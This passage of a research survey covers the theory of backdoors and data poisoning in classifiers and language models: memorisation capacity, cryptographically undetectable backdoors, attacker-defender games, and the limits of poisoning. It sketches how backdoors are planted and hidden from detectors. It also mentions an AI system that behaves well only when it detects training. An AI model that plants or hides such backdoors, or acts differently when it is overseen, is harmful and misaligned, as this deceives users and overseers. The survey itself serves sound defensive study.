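Clean inputs keep their scores exactly, and a large enough $c$ gives every triggered input the label $t$. The memorisation capacity is at least $d-s$, the number of unused directions, and a capacity of $k$ lets the attacker plant $k$ backdoors at once. If there are enough unused directions, a random direction usually works, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data looks like.

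If the data fills a solid convex region, linear classifiers have a capacity of 0, because any shift of the boundary through the region changes the label of some ordinary inputs. The attack is then impossible, but only under a strict definition of success that requires the learner to be able to fit all the clean and poisoned data perfectly. Real attackers can accept a few errors. The traffic-sign backdoors, for example, lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs.

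### Filtering the poison or learning despite it

Manoj and Blum also ask whether a defender could train a safe classifier without identifying the poison. In their filtering problem, the defender deletes enough poisoned examples that training on the rest produces a classifier no permitted trigger can fool. In their robust learning problem, the defender may produce such a classifier by any method.

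They prove that a filter for poisoned data gives a robust learner if at most a third of the data is poisoned. They also prove that a robust learner gives a filter if at most a sixth is poisoned and the learner can tolerate twice the actual share. Clever training therefore can't avoid the difficulty of filtering, at least in terms of how much data it needs.

The defender has to know the set of possible triggers and be able to minimise the error under the worst of them:

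$$\mathcal{L}(h,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{\text{triggers } g}\ \mathbf{1}\big[h(g(x)) \neq y\big]$$

Listing the possible triggers is realistic when they are small changes to a picture, and the lowest worst-case error that training can reach can also be used to detect poisoning. In a test on handwritten digits, this error rose with the share of poisoned data. Nobody can list every phrase, style and topic that might act as a trigger in text, so the equivalence offers little practical help for language models.

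### How training builds the detector

Memorisation capacity establishes that a suitable function exists, and the proof assumes a learner that always finds one. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* examines the training itself, in a model small enough to solve exactly:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

The squared term can detect a trigger because it is large when the input extends far along the direction $u$. Without poisoned data, training sets $\beta$ to zero. If a fraction $\pi$ of one category carries a trigger of strength $\alpha$ along a suitable direction, $\beta$ becomes proportional to $-\pi\alpha^2$. The squared term then pushes a triggered input towards the attacker's label by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$, compared with $\pi\alpha^2$ in a purely linear model.

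To keep the same success rate with a hundredth of the poison, an attacker would need a trigger 10 times as strong against the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong against the model with a detector. The analysis fixes $u$ at its best direction for the trigger. When gradient descent learned $u$ as well, the overlap between $u$ and the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

In the paper's formula, success with a fixed trigger depends on the poisoned fraction $\pi$, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow with the dataset. The formula therefore doesn't support Souly's finding that a near-constant number is enough, although the paper presents its theorem as the theoretical counterpart of that finding. The learner in the theorem minimises average error, so the clean data can outweigh the poison. Manoj and Blum's count can stay constant because their learner has to fit every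 example.

The text also misstates one consequence of its own formula. It says that triggers are easier for an attacker to use along directions in which the data varies a lot, but the formula implies the opposite. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) supports the formula, finding that the direction of least variation is best for the attacker in a related family of models. It also finds that a trigger's effect peaks at a finite strength, so making the trigger more conspicuous eventually weakens the backdoor.

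A single poisoned training example can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves this for an attacker who knows the architecture, the learning algorithm and bounds on the data, and can query the poisoned model. An attacker who posts text on the web for an unknown crawler to collect has none of that information.

### What "undetectable" means

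Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a malicious trainer. A bank pays a firm to train a classifier for loan applications, and the firm keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can calculate a slight change to any application that reverses the classifier's decision. This change is the trigger, and it may differ from one application to the next.

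Their definitions concern efficient detectors, meaning algorithms whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. With query access, a detector can submit inputs and read the answers. The backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient detector can find an input on which the backdoored and honest models differ. With access to the weights, the detector $A$ receives the complete model, and undetectability means that

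$$\Big|\Pr[A(F_{\text{honest}})=1] - \Pr[A(F_{\text{backdoored}})=1]\Big|$$

is negligible for every efficient $A$. The probabilities include the randomness of training, so the comparison is between two ways of producing models.

For query access, the construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature, which is a string tied to a message, but anyone can check it with a public key. Goldwasser and colleagues treat part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. A checking circuit runs beside the honest classifier and overrides its answer whenever the signature is valid. This resembles the three-network arrangement that Gu's team described, with a detector that only the attacker knows how to activate. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one without the key.

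The signature scheme requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their existence is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. But the construction doesn't hide the circuit that checks signatures, so someone who reads the weights might recognise it.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights is harder. The 2022 constructions do this for networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and fixed and training sets only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. In one construction, adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit, and so of the answer. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of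 points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. A second construction relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which involves finding a few coordinates that vary together in very noisy data.

These theorems don't show that a data-only attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor. The hidden-weight attacker is the trainer, who runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's own examples and tampers only with the random numbers. A data-only attacker can't choose those numbers and has to alter the examples instead, which leaves evidence that a defender might find.

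The theorems don't rule out undetectable poisoning either. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that defences such as spectral signatures would probably stop it. This argument is weak, because spectral signatures barely helped against some of the poisoned datasets that Khaddaj's team later tested.

A client could ask the trainer to prove that the training was honest, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. The same paper shows how to rewrite any network so that it behaves identically but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an input can neutralise the key if the key's change to the input is smaller than the noise.

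### Larger networks and stronger guarantees

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) presents a working implementation of the lattice-based construction. Other researchers have extended the guarantees to deeper networks, but they also assume an attacker who controls the weights or the randomness.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) drops the limit on the detector's computing power. The networks it covers can have many layers, but the first must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The attacker changes only how the first matrix is drawn. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, no detector can gain an advantage of more than $\sqrt{m/n}$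 over guessing. This bound falls slowly as compression increases, and is still about 0.1 at 100-fold compression.

The key in this construction makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, whereas the 2022 keys make similar inputs produce different answers. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that someone without the key to the lattice-based construction can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so that backdoor, though well hidden, gives the key holder no special power.

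*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that edits the weights of trained image classifiers. The edits add a faint signal and cover it with random noise. Assuming that sparse PCA is hard, no efficient detector can distinguish the result from the same classifier with only noise added. The guarantee doesn't cover a comparison with the original weights. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate was above 93%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points across the experiments. An owner who knew the original accuracy might well notice the larger drops.

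For language models, an earlier construction by Draguns and colleagues writes cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights. Even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this is still weaker than full undetectability, because a defender might recognise that the model has been altered. Kalavasis and colleagues construct undetectable backdoors for language models using a cryptographic method for scrambling programs. Bogdanov's team objects that the method is far from practical and that even the models without backdoors used for comparison must contain scrambled circuits.

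### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who only has to decide, while the model is in use, whether a particular input is a trigger. This is easier than judging a model in isolation.

The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and an honest function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of yes-or-no functions. Chance then draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$. Once the attacker has seen $x^*$, they choose a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must satisfy

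$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which pair it received. It can read the function's full description and draw labelled examples from it, but the attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

The random trigger is essential. If the attacker knew $x^*$ before choosing $f$, they could start with a function that treats $x^*$ as a special case and then move the special case elsewhere. The defender would see a function with one odd input, and an unrelated input, whether or not the function was backdoored.

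With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})$. The winning method is to learn a new function from about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples labelled by the suspect one. Since $f$ and $f^*$ differ so rarely, at least four out of five such samples contain no input on which they disagree, and a function learned from one of these will probably give the honest answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the suspect function disagrees with it.

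That method can take exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it in the vote, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse is false, because the paper constructs a class, using a shared source of random answers, that a defender can protect efficiently but no efficient algorithm can learn. The class of all logic circuits of reasonable size can't be defended efficiently if one-way functions and secure program scrambling exist. An attacker can then change a circuit's answer on one input and scramble the circuit so thoroughly that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.

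Some defences work without learning, including one for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input to reach an answer. When all inputs are equally likely, few of them reach a very long branch. If two trees differ on only a few inputs, those inputs must follow a long branch in at least one of the trees, so the defender only needs to check how many tests the suspect input went through. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer.

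These theorems don't cover the usual backdoor, where the attacker chooses the trigger and the triggered input, such as a stop sign with a yellow square, isn't a random draw from ordinary traffic photographs. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game in which the attacker can choose the inputs but not the distribution, and concludes that the two sets of definitions can't be ranked by difficulty. A large VC dimension also narrows the guarantee. If the VC dimension of a network's class were a billion, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that changed far fewer than one answer in a billion.

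The impossibility result doesn't apply to a data-only attacker, who can't put a scrambled circuit in the model. Christiano's team considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce such a circuit, although a trained network may be hard to interpret for other reasons. They leave open whether circuits with few layers are efficiently defendable. They study backdoors because an AI system might behave well only when it detects that it is in training, and they acknowledge that nobody would choose the trigger at random in that case.

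*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that removing a backdoor without detecting it also has limits. For arbitrary data distributions, a defender who can query a suspect model can't clean it with substantially fewer examples than learning from scratch would take. The paper's efficient methods therefore apply only to particular kinds of function and distribution.

### Trigger detectors that poisoned labels can't teach

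Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether poisoning alone could plant a trigger detector that the attacker can use but nobody else can reconstruct. The attacker provides a sample $S$ of inputs, and the training response to each depends on whether the detector $P$ counts it as triggered. Let $\text{Train}(S)$ be the resulting model, and let $B$ report whether that model produces the payload on an input $x$. Then

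$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S),\, x\big)$$

is a trigger detector learned from examples. If the backdoor works, $h_S$ agrees with $P$ on nearly all inputs, so the attacker's training run is itself an algorithm for learning $P$. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the detector about as well. And if no efficient algorithm can learn $P$ from examples, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels.

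Kaneko tested this with two kinds of rule on sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Both multiply the numbers $x$ by secret weights $k$ and check the remainder after division by 1,024:

$$P(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad (k\cdot x) \bmod 1024 \ \ge\ 512$$

In the simple rule, $k$ picks out one secret position, so the trigger is a large number in that position. In the mixed rule, $k$ gives every position a random weight. The table shows results with 10,000 triggered training examples. Each figure averages the accuracy on triggered and untriggered inputs, so 50% is chance. "Defender" is a second model trained on labelled examples to detect triggered inputs.

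| Model | Simple rule: backdoor | Simple rule: defender | Mixed rule: backdoor | Mixed rule: defender | Mixed rule: backdoor on its training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% | 87% |

The models memorised most of the training examples for the mixed rule but learned nothing that worked on new ones. Kaneko explains this with an older argument about parity, the task of telling whether a secret subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. There are exponentially many possible secrets, and the rules they define are almost uncorrelated. The average error that guides gradient training therefore barely changes between secrets, so the gradient contains almost no information about which rule is correct. A network's architecture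 may allow it to compute a detector that poisoned data can't teach it, and an attacker who writes the weights directly can install such a detector.

Sixteen numbers are far too few for cryptographic security, so this experiment shows the limits of gradient training, not of every efficient algorithm. The theorem also applies only when the poisoned examples resemble the triggered inputs the model later receives. Clean-label and hidden-trigger attacks break that condition by altering the training images in ways the later inputs don't share.

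The strongest assumption is that the defender already has a representative set of labelled triggers. Someone who downloads a suspect model has none, and Kaneko says explicitly that reconstructing a detector is a different problem from noticing a backdoor or finding a first trigger. One experiment tests how well a defender can do without being given triggers. The trigger consisted of up to ten phrases that all had to be present. A trigger-inversion program, given the payload, proposed inputs, and the backdoored model's behaviour on each input served as its label. These labels were as useful as the true ones when the trigger had one or two phrases, but with ten phrases the defender failed to reach 95% accuracy in most runs, even with 10,000 examples.
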